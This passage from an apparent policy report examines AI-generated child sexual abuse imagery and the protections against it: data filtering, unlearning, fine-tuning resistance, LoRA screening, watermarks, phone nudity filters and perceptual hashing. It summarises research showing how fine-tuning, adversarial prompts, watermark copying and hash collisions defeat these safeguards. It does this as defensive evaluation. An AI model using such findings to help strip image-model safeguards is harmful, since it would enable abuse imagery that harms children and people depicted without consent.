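The most disputed question is whether viewing synthetic CSAM makes someone more likely to abuse a child in person. The IWF states in its executive summary that AI-generated CSAM "increases the risk of contact offending", but later in the same report it says only that it "may increase the risk of escalation". Ó Ciardha and colleagues, whom the IWF cites for this, also write "may".

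The IWF also relies on a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children. Of 5,171 respondents, 44% said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact after viewing it. The survey concerned CSAM in general, not AI-generated images. It also can't show whether viewing the material led people to seek contact, because people with a stronger sexual interest in children may be more likely to do both. A related study by Insoll and colleagues, which has the same problem with causation, found that people who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact.

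In contrast, population-level work by Diamond and colleagues (2011) suggests that wider access to pornography, including CSAM, may go along with lower rates of sexual offences. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, who cite this work, warn that such studies are hard to interpret because nobody controlled the conditions. Many other things can change in a country alongside access to pornography.

The philosophers Moen and Sterri set out an argument for tolerating some fictional material before modern image generators existed. If no real child is involved, they suggested, making and using the material may not be inherently harmful, and it might even give some people an alternative to abusing a child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues raise several objections:

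- Some widely used models learned from data that included CSAM, and many AI-generated images depict real children.
- Users can make material more extreme than anything they could otherwise find.
- Other harm-reduction measures, such as supplying controlled drugs, involve measured doses and supervision, while people generate images in private and without limit.
- Online groups may encourage the idea that nobody is harmed and discourage members from seeking help.

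The objection about real children doesn't apply to a wholly fictional image from a model trained on clean data. The argument then depends largely on how the image affects the viewer's behaviour, which nobody has established. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the evidence linking harm-minimising beliefs to offending as scant. They place the burden of proof on anyone who claims the material is harmless, but leave open whether a carefully controlled alternative, distinct from CSAM, could help some people avoid offending.

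The case against synthetic CSAM doesn't depend on settling this question, because such images can also hamper investigations. IWF analysts sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child and that the event never happened. Some offenders exploit the confusion by claiming that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) puts synthetic CSAM in its own category, partly because society treats generating it, and not only distributing it, as a harm.

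### Fraud, impersonation and harm to users

Child abuse hotlines record some crimes that combine deception with sexual abuse, but they don't measure how often people use image or video models for ordinary fraud or impersonation. NCMEC warns, without giving a count, that offenders can use AI to create fake accounts and approach children through them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn, also without a count, that extortionists may add cloned voices.

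Financial sexual extortion is better documented. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports a day in 2025, 37% more than the year before, and knows of at least three dozen American boys who took their own lives after becoming victims. In many cases, the offender used a fake account to persuade a boy to send a real picture. NCMEC doesn't state how many cases involved AI, so its figures don't measure how much image models have added to the crime.

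Users can also harm themselves. Teenagers who make sexual images of classmates risk prosecution, often without understanding the consequences. Among the CSAM users studied by Insoll and colleagues, a substantial share feared that their viewing would escalate into other sexual behaviour. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which some compulsive pornography users look for increasingly novel or taboo material. None of this research measures harm to adults who generate lawful sexual images at home, so it offers little support for protecting them from their own choices.

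### Tracing the harm to open-weight models

The best evidence on CSAM is what offenders write to one another. The IWF calls open-source models their "tool of choice". On some dark-web forums, its analysts saw people advise against cloud services such as Grok Imagine because the provider might keep records or identify users. Some forums banned members for trying to use such services. In December 2025, analysts found 202 specialised models on one forum, some of which could reproduce the likeness of known victims or child actors.

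Tangermann reports that Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told Bloomberg offenders were using more than 500 open-source models for CSAM, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. The number of images may not have grown by the same proportion, since a few models may account for most of the use.

The observations are convincing evidence that some committed offenders prefer to run open-weight models on their own computers. They don't establish what share of all AI-generated CSAM is made locally. That share is probably lower than the forums suggest, because forums devoted to anonymity attract people who want to avoid companies' servers.

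NCMEC's data have the opposite bias, because more than 99% of the reports it received in 2025 came from online companies. Someone who generates images offline appears in the data only if a file or message later reaches a service that reports it, or if a member of the public finds out. Most of the 30,000 reports of attempts with an uploaded file and a text prompt probably describe hosted services.

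Victim surveys are even less informative about the software, because people who discover a fake of themselves usually can't tell what made it. Abuse among classmates often involves nudification apps. In October 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 such apps in the two companies' stores, with or without parental controls. Some nudification apps run open-weight models on their servers, so researchers can't divide a victim count by model without knowing which apps people used.

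An image file may contain metadata that lists the model, software and LoRAs used to make it. But users can remove this metadata, and it doesn't show whether they ran the model at home or on a rented server.

Local use is linked more strongly to CSAM than to NCII of adults. People who make CSAM have more reason to avoid services that could report them, and analysts have seen them discuss this. People who want a fake nude of an adult can choose from many hosted services that will make one.

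Police can still reach some people who make AI-generated CSAM. Ó Ciardha and colleagues mention prosecutions of people who created and sold it, and cite Europol (2025) on coordinated international operations against its creators and distributors. Investigators can follow payments, shared files and contacts between buyers and sellers. Someone who makes images alone and never shares them leaves far fewer leads.

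## Laboratory tests of protections built into models

Some committed offenders run open-weight models on their own computers because no company can watch them there. To work against them, a protection has to hold up even when the user can change the model's weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them harder.

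Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, express the cost as time:

time to succeed = time to alter the model + (time per picture × pictures needed)

Users of a closed model usually can't alter it, so its developer can concentrate on making the number of pictures needed very large. With an open-weight model, the time needed to alter it matters more. Creţu and colleagues argue that altering one should take about as much effort as training a new model. But training the first Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of hours of graphics-card time, while common ways of fine-tuning them take less than an hour.

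### Why researchers test with stand-ins

Generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even to test a safeguard. Kale and colleagues describe what different groups are allowed to do, mainly from an American perspective.

| Group | Access CSAM | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | no | no | no |
| AI developers | only in limited cases | only in limited cases | no |
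| Reporting hotlines | yes | yes | no |
| Police | yes | yes | yes |

Only the police are allowed to do everything a full test requires, and they may lack the money or expertise. Some developers test harmless stand-ins instead, and others avoid such tests. A British legal defence for authorised testers is meant to reduce this gap in testing.

Testing a filter with a harmless stand-in for CSAM gives better evidence that the filter fails than that it works. If a filter can't stop a model from drawing something simple and harmless, there is little reason to rely on it against motivated offenders. A filter that blocks the stand-in may still fail against CSAM, perhaps because the researchers tried too few ways around it. Even a failed test isn't conclusive, since CSAM is more complex than any harmless substitute and a model may be worse at producing it.

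Adult nudity doesn't pose the same legal obstacle, so some researchers test protections directly on pornographic images. But these tests measure sexual content in general, not whether a protection would stop someone from making a fake nude of a particular adult.

### Filtering the training data

A model may still be able to produce CSAM even if its developer removes all known CSAM from the training data. If the model has learned what children look like and what adult sexual content looks like, it may be able to combine them. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual material. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow these organisations' recommendations.

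Creţu and colleagues tested this approach with "a child wearing glasses" as the stand-in. Glasses took the place of sexual conduct because they too can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see a child. The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding pictures of children. The best one found 94% of them in a sample from a collection of 2.3 million captioned images. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.
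2. They trained one model from scratch on the full collection and another on the filtered one, keeping everything else the same. They repeated this with a collection of 34.3 million pictures, where the chosen method found only 87% of the children.
3. They asked the models for pictures of children wearing glasses, and people rated whether the results showed one.

The filter made the task harder, but not by much. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

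1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes is n. If each attempt has a 23% chance of success (r = 23%), eleven attempts give a 94.4% chance and twelve give 95.7%, so n is 12. No filtered model needed more than 12 attempts. The one trained on the larger collection needed nine, and automatic searches for better prompts reduced the numbers to nine and seven.

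A model can combine "child" and "glasses" because training adjusts one set of weights for all captions. Each word changes the prediction in its own way, and a prompt with both words can bring about both changes. The model can learn about glasses from pictures of adults, so it needs pictures of children only to learn what a child looks like. The 6% that the filter missed in the smaller collection came to about 9,800 pictures, and about 519,000 remained in the larger one.

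Some of the remaining children may have been wearing glasses, in which case the model had already seen the combination. Kale and colleagues ruled this out in a smaller experiment with photographs of celebrities. They trained models on 4,000 people with a certain hair colour and no glasses, and on between 64 and 4,000 people with glasses but not that hair colour.

With 750 pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the generated faces were blonde and wore glasses. With 1,000 pictures, the share rose to 1.5%. This version measured how often the combination appeared without steering. In a second version, with black hair, the researchers steered the model towards the combination to measure how easily someone who wanted it could get it. They obtained it 9% of the time with only 64 pictures of glasses, and 27% of the time with 250. Filtering might therefore have to be much more thorough to prevent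 deliberate combinations than accidental ones. The models were small and the faces low-resolution, so the thresholds may be quite different for commercial models.

Filtering protected much less after Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children. On the smaller collection, the model then needed one more attempt than an unfiltered model, and on the larger, it needed no more. The children in the filtered models' pictures still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models, down from seven or eight years before fine-tuning. Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers taught the models to depict a particular child, although this test involved only three child actors and five raters.

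Fine-tuning can teach a model to depict something even if a perfect filter had kept it out of the training data. To simulate such a filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

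Filtering has had better results in some language models. *Open Technical Problems* reports that removing a whole field of science or engineering from the training data can create a more durable safeguard, but removing simpler things, such as toxic language, doesn't. The appearance of children or of nudity is probably one of the simpler things, because a model can learn a great deal from a few pictures, and anyone can find them.

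Filtering also makes the models worse for lawful users in some ways. The filtered models drew older women when asked for a "mother", and the model trained on the larger collection was worse at drawing playgrounds and more likely to draw women as paintings. Using a detector with fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects but introduced others. The side effects mostly did not show up in standard measures of image quality, so a developer who checks only those measures may not notice them.

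### Unlearning

A developer who finds a problem after training may not be able to afford to start again. Unlearning, also called concept erasure, alters the finished model instead. The training reduces one ability and tries to preserve the rest, which amounts to making this score as low as possible:

score = unwanted ability − λ × ordinary ability

The developer uses the number λ to set how much weight training gives to keeping the model's ability to make ordinary pictures. If λ is too low, the model may forget far more than the developer intended, and if it is too high, the unwanted ability may survive.

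Unlearning often leaves much of a concept in the model. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a set of tests for erased models, covers inputs other than written prompts, which most erasure methods weren't designed for. It describes current methods as mainly disrupting the link between words and pictures without fully removing the concept. A model can then stop responding to a word but keep most of what it needs to draw the thing. Kale and colleagues add that these methods give only probabilistic guarantees. For CSAM, they want proof that the abuse images have no remaining effect on the model, which so far requires retraining it without them.

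Unlearning makes more sense where users can't access the weights. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) says that Civitai uses a form of it to prevent CSAM in its own online image generator. Users of that service can try different prompts but can't retrain the model.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

Some researchers try to make a model hard to retrain, which they call immunisation. The formula for the score stays the same, but "unwanted ability" is now measured after someone has fine-tuned the model to restore it. An example with invented marks out of 100 and λ = 1 shows why this can lead to a different choice.

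| | Unwanted ability at release | Unwanted ability after fine-tuning | Ordinary ability | Unlearning score | Immunisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 80 | 90 | −85 | −10 |
| Model B | 15 | 30 | 85 | −70 | −55 |

Lower scores are better. Model A looks safer on the day of release, but Model B is safer once people start to retrain the models. Model B is also slightly worse at generating ordinary pictures.

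Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried one such method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their training alternates between two kinds of step. One trains the model on ordinary pictures, and the other increases its error on unwanted pictures and pushes its internal responses to them towards random noise. The method changes the internal responses because a model can produce poor output while its inner layers still hold useful information, which fine-tuning can quickly recover.

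In a test with Van Gogh's style, a model with ordinary concept erasure had relearned the style by step 100 of fine-tuning. GIFT blocked relearning completely until about step 600. After that, the model could produce near copies of the paintings it was retrained on, but it couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. An older immunisation method called IMMA resisted better than GIFT, with the model producing only noise, but it did more harm to the model's ability to make unrelated pictures.

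In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) applied immunisation to pornographic content. They retrained the decoder, which produces the final pixels, to return a blank for sexual images. Users can't simply switch it off like a separate safety filter, because the model needs a decoder to produce any picture. The researchers then repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjusted the weights to make the attack less effective.

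Their tests included 931 sexual prompts written to get past safeguards. A prompt counted as successful if at least one of five attempts produced an unsafe picture. ESD and SafeGen, in the table below, are earlier unlearning methods.

| Model | Successful prompts | Fine-tuning before the protection failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unprotected | 40% | not applicable |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data | 32% | not tested |
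| SafeGen | 40% | about 10 steps |
| ESD | 9% | about 2 steps |
| PATRONUS | 3% | more than 500 steps |

PATRONUS withstood up to 500 steps of fine-tuning with up to 2,000 pictures. Beyond that, the model began to produce occasional unsafe images. The protection had little effect on ordinary pictures. A standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better) rose from 23.4 to 23.6, and about 1% of harmless prompts triggered the protection.

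A fall from 40% to 3% is a substantial obstacle for someone who only downloads the model and types prompts, but a much smaller one for someone who knows how to fine-tune. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps in 16 minutes on one professional graphics card. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, but several hundred would clearly take closer to minutes than to the months that retraining from scratch could take. Anyone who succeeds can also share the altered model with everyone else.

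The developers of GIFT and PATRONUS tested their own methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, independently tested four other methods, including IMMA. On image generators, they used the styles of five artists as stand-ins. They first imitated the attacker that each method's designers had planned for, then changed the pictures, the training settings or the model's starting weights, one at a time.

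These changes substantially weakened the protection. In many cases, the immunised model relearned the forbidden content nearly as well as an unprotected one, and sometimes at least as quickly. The researchers' explanation is that the models had learned to resist a particular attack. Developers have to choose which attack to simulate before release, and an attacker can then use a different one.

GIFT and PATRONUS weren't among the four methods tested, so they may do better. PATRONUS, for example, was trained against attacks that used a range of training settings. But its designers thought of those attacks themselves, and the independent study found good results from designers' own tests to be misleading. Kale and colleagues point out that immunising models against CSAM is also difficult because these methods usually need examples of the content they are supposed to block, and developers generally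 can't train on CSAM. Researchers have largely not explored methods that would let people fine-tune a model on depictions of children or on adult sexual content, but not on both together.

### Screening add-ons without making images

Model-sharing sites can't rely on developers to make fine-tuning impossible, but they can check the LoRAs that people upload. People usually test what a model can do by prompting it and looking at the pictures. Civitai reports that users trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. Testing that many would be a huge task, and testing suspected CSAM models this way would be illegal.

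Uploaders' descriptions are an unreliable substitute. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected information on 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting site and found detailed training records for only 21%. Sites can also compare uploads with a list of known abusive models, but Kale and colleagues note that the usual method recognises only exact copies.

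Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a test called Gaussian probing. It loads a LoRA into its base model and starts the usual process of removing noise, but gives the model no prompt and never turns the result into a picture. The software records activity in the model's inner layers and averages it over many samples of random noise:

signature = average inner activity over all noise samples and steps

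A classifier then compares the signature with those of LoRAs whose training content is known. The idea is that training on sexual images changes how the model responds even to meaningless noise.

The team first trained 1,000 LoRAs on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography to check that the method could tell them apart. They then tested it on real CSAM LoRAs held by authorised organisations, without handling any abuse images. The method detected all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless LoRAs for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of adult pornographic LoRAs, though some of these may have been trained on CSAM.

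This is the most direct evidence on any of the protections, because it doesn't rely on a stand-in. The samples are small, though. A detector that misses 15% of abusive LoRAs would still catch all 18 about one time in 20:

0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05

The researchers themselves present the result as a sign that the groups are separable, and not as near-perfect detection in real use.

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, read the LoRA file without running a model. The product BA that a LoRA adds to a table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength, an input direction it responds to and an output direction it adds. The method takes the output direction of the strongest pattern in each layer and passes these directions to a classifier. Making the whole LoRA stronger or weaker changes the strengths but not the directions, so it wouldn't hide the LoRA's purpose.

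The researchers used age as the stand-in and trained 300 LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. Given one LoRA from an age group and one from outside it, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 99.3% of the time, averaged over the three groups. Gaussian probing scored 96.7% and needed a graphics card. The classifier was also supposed to stay uncertain about LoRAs unrelated to age, and it gave no confident wrong answers on the 627 tested. When the researchers hid the age content so that only a special word would bring it out, the classifier still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time, and 96% for children.

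This detector recognises children, not abuse, so a LoRA for illustrating children's books could trigger it. A site would also need to find out whether the LoRA had learned sexual content. Each base model needs its own detector, and the researchers didn't test LoRAs that change only the text encoder. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector and withheld the details.

Neither method detects everything that abusers could make with add-ons. Suriyakumar and colleagues look for LoRAs trained directly on abuse images, which does not cover harm from combining several LoRAs. Detection is harder still for NCII of adults, because the weights don't show whether the person depicted consented.

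### What a site would do with the alarms

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when abusive files are rare. Suppose a site screens 100,000 add-ons, of which 1% are abusive. The detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

abusive add-ons flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

innocent add-ons flagged = 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

total flagged = 950 + 1,980 = 2,930

Of the flagged add-ons, 32% are abusive, and the detector misses 50 abusive ones. If just 0.1% of the uploads were abusive, it would flag 2,093 add-ons, of which 95, or under 5%, would be abusive.

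A second test would help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were completely unrelated, about 903 abusive and 40 innocent add-ons would fail both tests. Real detectors share some of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Africa and colleagues found that combining their method with Gaussian probing worked better than either alone on a broader set of subjects.

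Staff can't settle doubtful cases by generating pictures, and hotlines aren't allowed to do so either. The site could look at the uploader's history and example images, or hold the file back until someone has reviewed it. Delaying a harmless add-on for a day does its maker little harm, while reporting the maker to the police as a suspected child abuser could do serious harm. A detector with these error rates is therefore better for choosing files to review than for deciding whom to accuse.

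Screening can make abusive add-ons harder to find and keep a site from distributing them, but it can't reach files already in circulation. Africa and colleagues suggest that their method could also work on LoRAs that are found outside hosting sites and often have no description. Police could use it on a seized computer, for example, without generating new abuse images.

### Watermarks that identify the model

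A watermark is meant to help after someone has made a picture. Software adds a faint pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can read. Hotlines could use it to recognise synthetic images, and researchers could use it to track which models people misuse.

If a separate program adds the watermark, a local user can leave that program out. Kale and colleagues describe Stable Signature, which builds the watermark into the model's weights so that the model itself produces marked pictures. People can still damage this watermark by partly altering the finished picture, or perhaps by fine-tuning the model. Kale and colleagues propose research into models whose quality would drop sharply if someone fine-tuned them to remove the watermark, but no such model is ready for use.

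Every downloaded copy of a model normally contains the same watermark, so the watermark can identify the model but not the person who used it. Kale and colleagues report that watermarks which better withstand fine-tuning and erasure also tend to be easier to copy onto other images. An offender could copy a model's watermark onto a photograph of real abuse so that investigators believe the child isn't real.

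## Protections on the device and for people in photographs

Retraining a model doesn't defeat a check that runs separately on the phone or computer, but whoever controls the device can usually turn the check off. A parent may welcome a nudity filter on a child's phone, but an adult who makes abusive images at home can usually disable the filter on their own computer. People can protect themselves without changing anyone else's software by altering their photographs before posting them or by asking companies to block copies of an abusive picture.

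### Filters in local image programs

Stable Diffusion's standard safety filter checks each finished picture and blocks those it classes as sexual. In the 2022 paper *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues found that the filter's makers had documented it poorly. It targeted sexual content but not violence, and some disturbing pictures got past it easily.

Such a filter mainly protects users from pictures they didn't want. *NSFW Checker*, from older documentation for the local image program InvokeAI, warns that Stable Diffusion occasionally produces sexual images that nobody asked for. InvokeAI's filter blurred the pictures it flagged, and users chose during installation whether to turn it on.

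ComfyUI, another popular program for running models at home, leaves more to the user. RunComfy's *ComfyUI safety checker* describes a filter that users must find in a list of extensions and install themselves, which suggests that the basic program has none. ComfyOnline's *ComfyUI YetAnotherSafetyChecker* describes a second optional filter, which scores each picture and replaces it with a black one if the score reaches a threshold. Nudity usually scores 0.95 or more. The developer set the threshold at 0.8 to be cautious, but users can change it with a slider. A lower threshold catches more nudity but also blacks out more innocent pictures.

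Microsoft says that Cocreator, the image generator in its Paint program, creates unlimited pictures on the user's own computer, but its filter runs on Microsoft's servers, so the user must sign in and stay online. The computer's owner therefore can't delete the filter. However, users can't work offline, and at least some information about their requests has to leave the computer. The filter also covers only Paint, so the same person can avoid it by installing ComfyUI.

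A filter that is on by default inconveniences adults very little if they can turn it off. It can spare people an unpleasant surprise, and it may discourage someone who would try to undress a colleague in a photograph on a whim but wouldn't bother to find the setting. The size of that second benefit depends on how many people leave the filter on, which can't be determined from download counts. Few of the complete models that Wang and colleagues collected came with a filter.

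Parents can do more with a computer's ordinary controls than with a filter inside one program. If a child's account can't install software, the child can't switch to an unfiltered program, although websites that generate images remain a problem.

### How a phone detects nudity

Nudity detection on a phone uses a classifier, which is a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The phone shrinks the picture to a standard size, and the network scores it for nudity. If the score is above a threshold, the phone can blur the picture, warn the child or refuse to show it. All of this can happen without the picture leaving the phone.

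SafeToNet's *How HarmBlock Works* describes one such classifier. The British company trained it on more than 25 million images and compressed it to under 40 megabytes so that it would run on cheap phones. On a slower phone chip, the whole process takes about 0.185 seconds per picture. For video, the system checks several frames before reacting, so that one blurred frame doesn't trigger a block. Early versions sometimes mistook pigs and hairless animals for nudity.

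On SafeToNet's own benchmark, HarmBlock caught 92.78% of harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 0.54% of harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 97.78%. These three figures imply that about a quarter of the test pictures were harmful:

0.25 × 92.78% + 0.75 × 99.46% ≈ 97.8%

Far fewer than a quarter of the pictures on a typical child's phone are likely to be harmful, so the overall accuracy means little there and the two error rates are more useful. If the benchmark reflects ordinary use, a child who scrolls past 2,000 harmless pictures in a day would have about 11 blocked by mistake. About seven in 100 harmful pictures would get through, which matters more for a teenager looking for them than for one who comes across them by accident.

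Performance on real phones may be lower. HMD, a phone maker that builds HarmBlock AI into its devices, reports accuracy of "up to 95%" in user tests that SafeToNet ran (*How accurate is HarmBlock AI?*).

The IWF also tested HarmBlock on real CSAM, in a closed environment where SafeToNet's engineers never saw the pictures. At the most cautious threshold, the classifier flagged every picture as harmful, and a second stage recognised about 80% as CSAM. SafeToNet doesn't say how many pictures were in the sample. A phone that only blocks sexual images wouldn't need to distinguish CSAM from other sexual images, but a system meant to report CSAM to the police would miss about a fifth of the sample.

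### What Apple's protection covers

Apple's version, Communication Safety, comes with its phones, tablets and computers and is on by default for under-18s with a child account on the latest software. When a child receives a picture that may contain nudity, the device blurs it and offers help, such as messaging a trusted adult. It does much the same when the child tries to send one. Apple doesn't learn that the device detected anything unless the child chooses to report the sender.

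A child under 13 needs a parent's passcode to see the picture, if the parent has set one. Teenagers can view it after a series of warnings. According to Apple, adults can turn on a similar warning that blurs sensitive pictures until they choose to view them.

On a Mac, the child protection covers Messages, contact pictures, shared albums and pictures a child chooses to share in some other apps. A 14-year-old could therefore generate and view a nude picture on a Mac without a warning, but would see one when trying to send it through Messages. Apple lets other developers build its detector into their programs but doesn't require it. A volunteer project that makes a local image program could use the detector to filter pictures for children, but anyone could write a version without it.

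### The British plan for phones and tablets

In June 2026, the British government gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from sending nude images, the South China Morning Post reported in *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months* (2026). On 8 September, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament that the companies had made significant commitments but that these weren't enough, so the government would legislate.

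The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out three principles for the law:

- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image. The block must cover the whole device, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filter must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
- The only way to remove the block should be for an adult to pass a robust age check.

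The government hasn't given a date and says it will reconsider if companies introduce the protections themselves. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither company's system currently blocks nude images across the whole device. *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (AppleInsider, 2026) argues that Apple's tools are already robust. Both can be right, because Apple has a working detector but uses it mainly where people exchange pictures.

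Even the existing features are easy to overstate. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (2026), the minister said Apple's new age checks prevent children from receiving or sharing nude images in iMessage and FaceTime, but Apple describes warnings that a teenager can bypass and a feature that a parent can switch off.

The plan depends on age signals. Once the operating system has established that someone is a child, it can pass this on to its own features and to apps, which need only the age group. One check can serve many apps, so adults don't have to send identity documents to each of them. But under the British principles, a phone would treat adults who can't or won't prove their age as children, including for pictures they take of themselves.

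The government's main concern is real photographs that children take under pressure. Nandy told Parliament that children had made 91% of the images in question. The department describes the figure slightly differently, saying that 91% of the abuse reports the IWF recorded in 2024 contained some such material. A camera that blocks nude pictures could prevent some of this abuse. It can't stop an extortionist from using another computer to turn a clothed photograph of the child into a nude one, although the child's phone might block the result when it arrives.

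### Which image generators a phone filter would affect

A device-wide filter would affect hosted services more than local models. If a boy used his phone to upload a classmate's photograph to a nudification website, the filter would block the resulting picture, whichever website or model produced it. This could be a real obstacle, since many people who make such images are minors with little technical skill.

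Device protections would probably not affect someone who runs an image model on a gaming computer, because such computers mostly run Windows or Linux and Britain has been negotiating with Apple and Google. Nandy spoke of phones and tablets, but the department's announcement refers to safeguards on "all their devices", which might include laptops. Even if a law covered every computer, adults could turn the filter off after an age check, so it would do little to stop adults from making NCII at home.

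Imposing such a filter on adults would be much harder to justify, because it can't tell a picture of a consenting partner from one of a colleague. It would also require computers whose owners can't change the operating system. That would end the freedom to run one's own software for everyone, including the many people who have never generated a picture.

### Fingerprints of known images

Police, hotlines and online companies often look for copies of known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints called hashes. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes. A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same or nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly brightens a picture.

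Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the usual steps of perceptual hashing in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Software converts the picture to a standard size, measures features such as average colours or changes in brightness, and turns the measurements into a string of bits, or fingerprint. Another program compares this fingerprint with those on a list and reports a match if the difference is below a threshold. The list contains no pictures, so a company can search for CSAM without keeping any, although researchers have partly reconstructed pictures from some fingerprints.

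A newly generated picture's fingerprint isn't on any list, because nobody has reported the picture yet. Its maker can also run the same prompt with different starting noise to get another picture with a different fingerprint. If someone makes 40 fake nudes from one photograph of a woman and she finds and reports three, the list can stop copies of only those three.

Classifiers such as HarmBlock don't have this limitation, because they check for sexual content in general. But they can't determine whether an adult consented to a picture, whereas a fingerprint list can include an image because the person shown has objected to it.

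### The case for scanning private devices

End-to-end encryption makes fingerprint matching harder because only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it can't compare the attached pictures with a list. Client-side scanning moves the comparison to the user's device, before the device encrypts the message. Britain and the European Union have proposed it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who oppose it, note that several researchers and NCMEC, the American reporting centre, have called for automated detection because the number of CSAM reports is growing.

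Apple presented the most detailed design in 2021. An iPhone would compute a fingerprint, called a NeuralHash, for each picture the user uploaded to iCloud Photos, and compare the fingerprint with a list from child-safety organisations. Apple could decrypt the matching pictures only after an account passed a set number of matches, about 30 according to Apple engineers. Staff would check the pictures before anyone reported the user. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at "less than one in one trillion per year".

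This design was meant to answer the privacy objection by leaving everyone else's pictures unread. It would also have found some people whom no other measure reaches, such as a collector who stores known abuse images and never shares them. The benefit is narrower for image models because fingerprints don't detect newly generated CSAM. A scan could still find known abuse images that someone uses to train a LoRA, but Apple's would have missed them on a home computer that never uploaded them to iCloud.

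### The case against it

Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism from security and privacy experts, some of it about errors. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which hundreds of companies use on their servers, by searching 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces for different pictures with the same or nearly the same fingerprint.

A NeuralHash has 96 bits. If every bit were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, finding two different pictures with the same fingerprint would take about 2⁴⁸ attempts, or 281 trillion. The researchers found several such pairs after about 2¹⁶, or 65,536. On ordinary face photographs, NeuralHash behaved like an ideal fingerprint of only 30.7 bits. For a list of L fingerprints, the chance that one innocent picture matches something on it is then

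1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 2³⁰·⁷)ᴸ

This comes to about 0.06% for a list of one million, if the listed pictures resemble the tested ones. Someone with 5,000 photographs of faces would have about three false matches, far below Apple's threshold of 30. A list of ten million would produce nearly 30. False matches may also cluster, because a family's photographs tend to show the same few people in similar poses.

Apple's estimate of one in a trillion referred to accounts, after the threshold had removed most errors, so the new results don't directly refute it, but they do undermine a claim about PhotoDNA. The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion, a figure that comes from its co-creator, who didn't explain how he calculated it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate a rate of 0.51% for 100 million pictures at a strict threshold, and 16.1% at a looser one.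 Both systems also failed to match more than 20% of the pairs they should have recognised as the same picture.

The researchers had no access to CSAM and acknowledge that error rates may be somewhat lower for it. They note that Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% in 2024, after appeals. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results.

Other objections would remain even if fingerprints were accurate. Researchers had already shown that someone can alter an innocent-looking picture until it has the same NeuralHash as an illegal one, then send it to a person they want to incriminate. Anyone can study a scanner that runs on a billion phones, whereas a company can keep the design of one on its own servers secret. Apple's threshold and human review would make such an attack harder but not impossible.

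Critics also fear that governments would expand the list. The software on the phone compares fingerprints regardless of what they depict, so it could also search for political material or a leaked document. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn of its use against dissidents, whistleblowers and journalists, and say the risk of abuse would remain even with a perfect fingerprint.

It matters whom the device informs. A nudity filter on a child's phone shows a warning and can then discard the result, while a scanner for illegal images is designed to report what it finds to someone else. Stanciuc reports that privacy experts regard the British plan for phones as scanning too. A software update could later turn a filter that inspects every picture into a reporting system, but the plan doesn't currently require the device to report anyone.

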